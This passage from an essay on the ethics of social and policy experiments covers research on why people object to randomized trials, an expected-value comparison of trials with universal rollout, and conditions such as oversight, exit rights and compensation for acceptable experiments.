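The standard fits value experiments less well. Experts might agree that abolishing homework makes children happier and slightly worse at algebra, and still disagree about whether to do it. A trial would do little to settle this, because they already agree about the effects. They disagree about which goal matters more, and educational researchers have no special authority over parents or pupils on that question.

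Many people object to trials even when equipoise holds. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with more than 5,800 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that he put them on posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to doctors with either the badges or the posters to see which saved more lives. People found the badges and the posters acceptable but were more likely to object to the comparison. The same pattern appeared for several other policies, including some meant to reduce poverty.

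Robert Mislavsky and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. If some people dislike badges and others dislike posters, both groups will dislike an experiment that uses both. Meyer's team then asked the same people to rate the badges, the posters and the experiment, and many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Some of their reasons make sense, since researchers can treat people unequally and hide what they are doing. But participants who complained that patients hadn't consented to the experiment overlooked that nobody had asked the patients about the badges either.

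### A rule for everyone or a trial for some?

Suppose an untested rule has a 70% chance of making each person better off by 1 unit and a 30% chance of making each worse off by 3. A country of a million people that adopts it at once should expect to lose 200,000 units. If the country tries the rule on 10,000 people first and extends it only if it works, a failure harms 10,000 people instead of a million, and the country should expect to gain 691,000 units, ignoring the delay and assuming the trial gives the right answer.

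However, each participant should expect to lose 0.2, while everyone outside can expect to gain 0.7. The participants bear the risk for the others, who could compensate each of them with 0.9. That would total 9,000, or a little over 1% of what the others expect to gain.

The main argument for imposing the rule on everyone is that the people who make it will have to live by it too. A minister has a stronger reason to be careful about new schools if her own children will attend them than if she can test them in a poor district that rarely votes for her party. A trial can also be the worse choice when it withholds something already known to work, or when the harm to participants is permanent and nobody could compensate them for it.

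With those exceptions, imposing an untested rule on everyone is harder to defend than running a trial, because it puts more people at risk and makes mistakes harder to detect. When a country suddenly abolishes private property, its citizens are in an experiment with no control group or end date. People may still accept such a rule more readily than a trial, because a confident order doesn't sound like an experiment.

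### Acceptable terms

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out all these experiments, along with ordinary parenthood and most laws. But organisers can meet other conditions, which should be stricter when the people affected are less able to object or leave.

Parents who place infants in a value experiment should have some evidence from children raised in similar ways, since expert disagreement about the benefits is not enough. They should change one practice at a time, so that they can go back. An outsider should examine the children regularly, compare them with children elsewhere, look at the worst-off as well as the average, and have the authority to intervene. Older children should have schooling that would let them live outside the community and the chance to talk privately with adults who do. Adults who leave should get enough money to start again, even if they left because they lost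 their faith.

Neighbours should have a vote on any change to the laws that apply to them or to the use of public property. They should also have legal protection against losing their homes, but not a veto over what newcomers believe. In policy trials, officials should choose participants by lottery from everyone the policy is meant for, tell them about the trial unless that would defeat its purpose, compensate anyone it leaves worse off, and publish an end date.

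Some kibbutzim came close to meeting the conditions for infants without planning to. They kept the daytime group care that seemed to suit children and let parents take them home at night.
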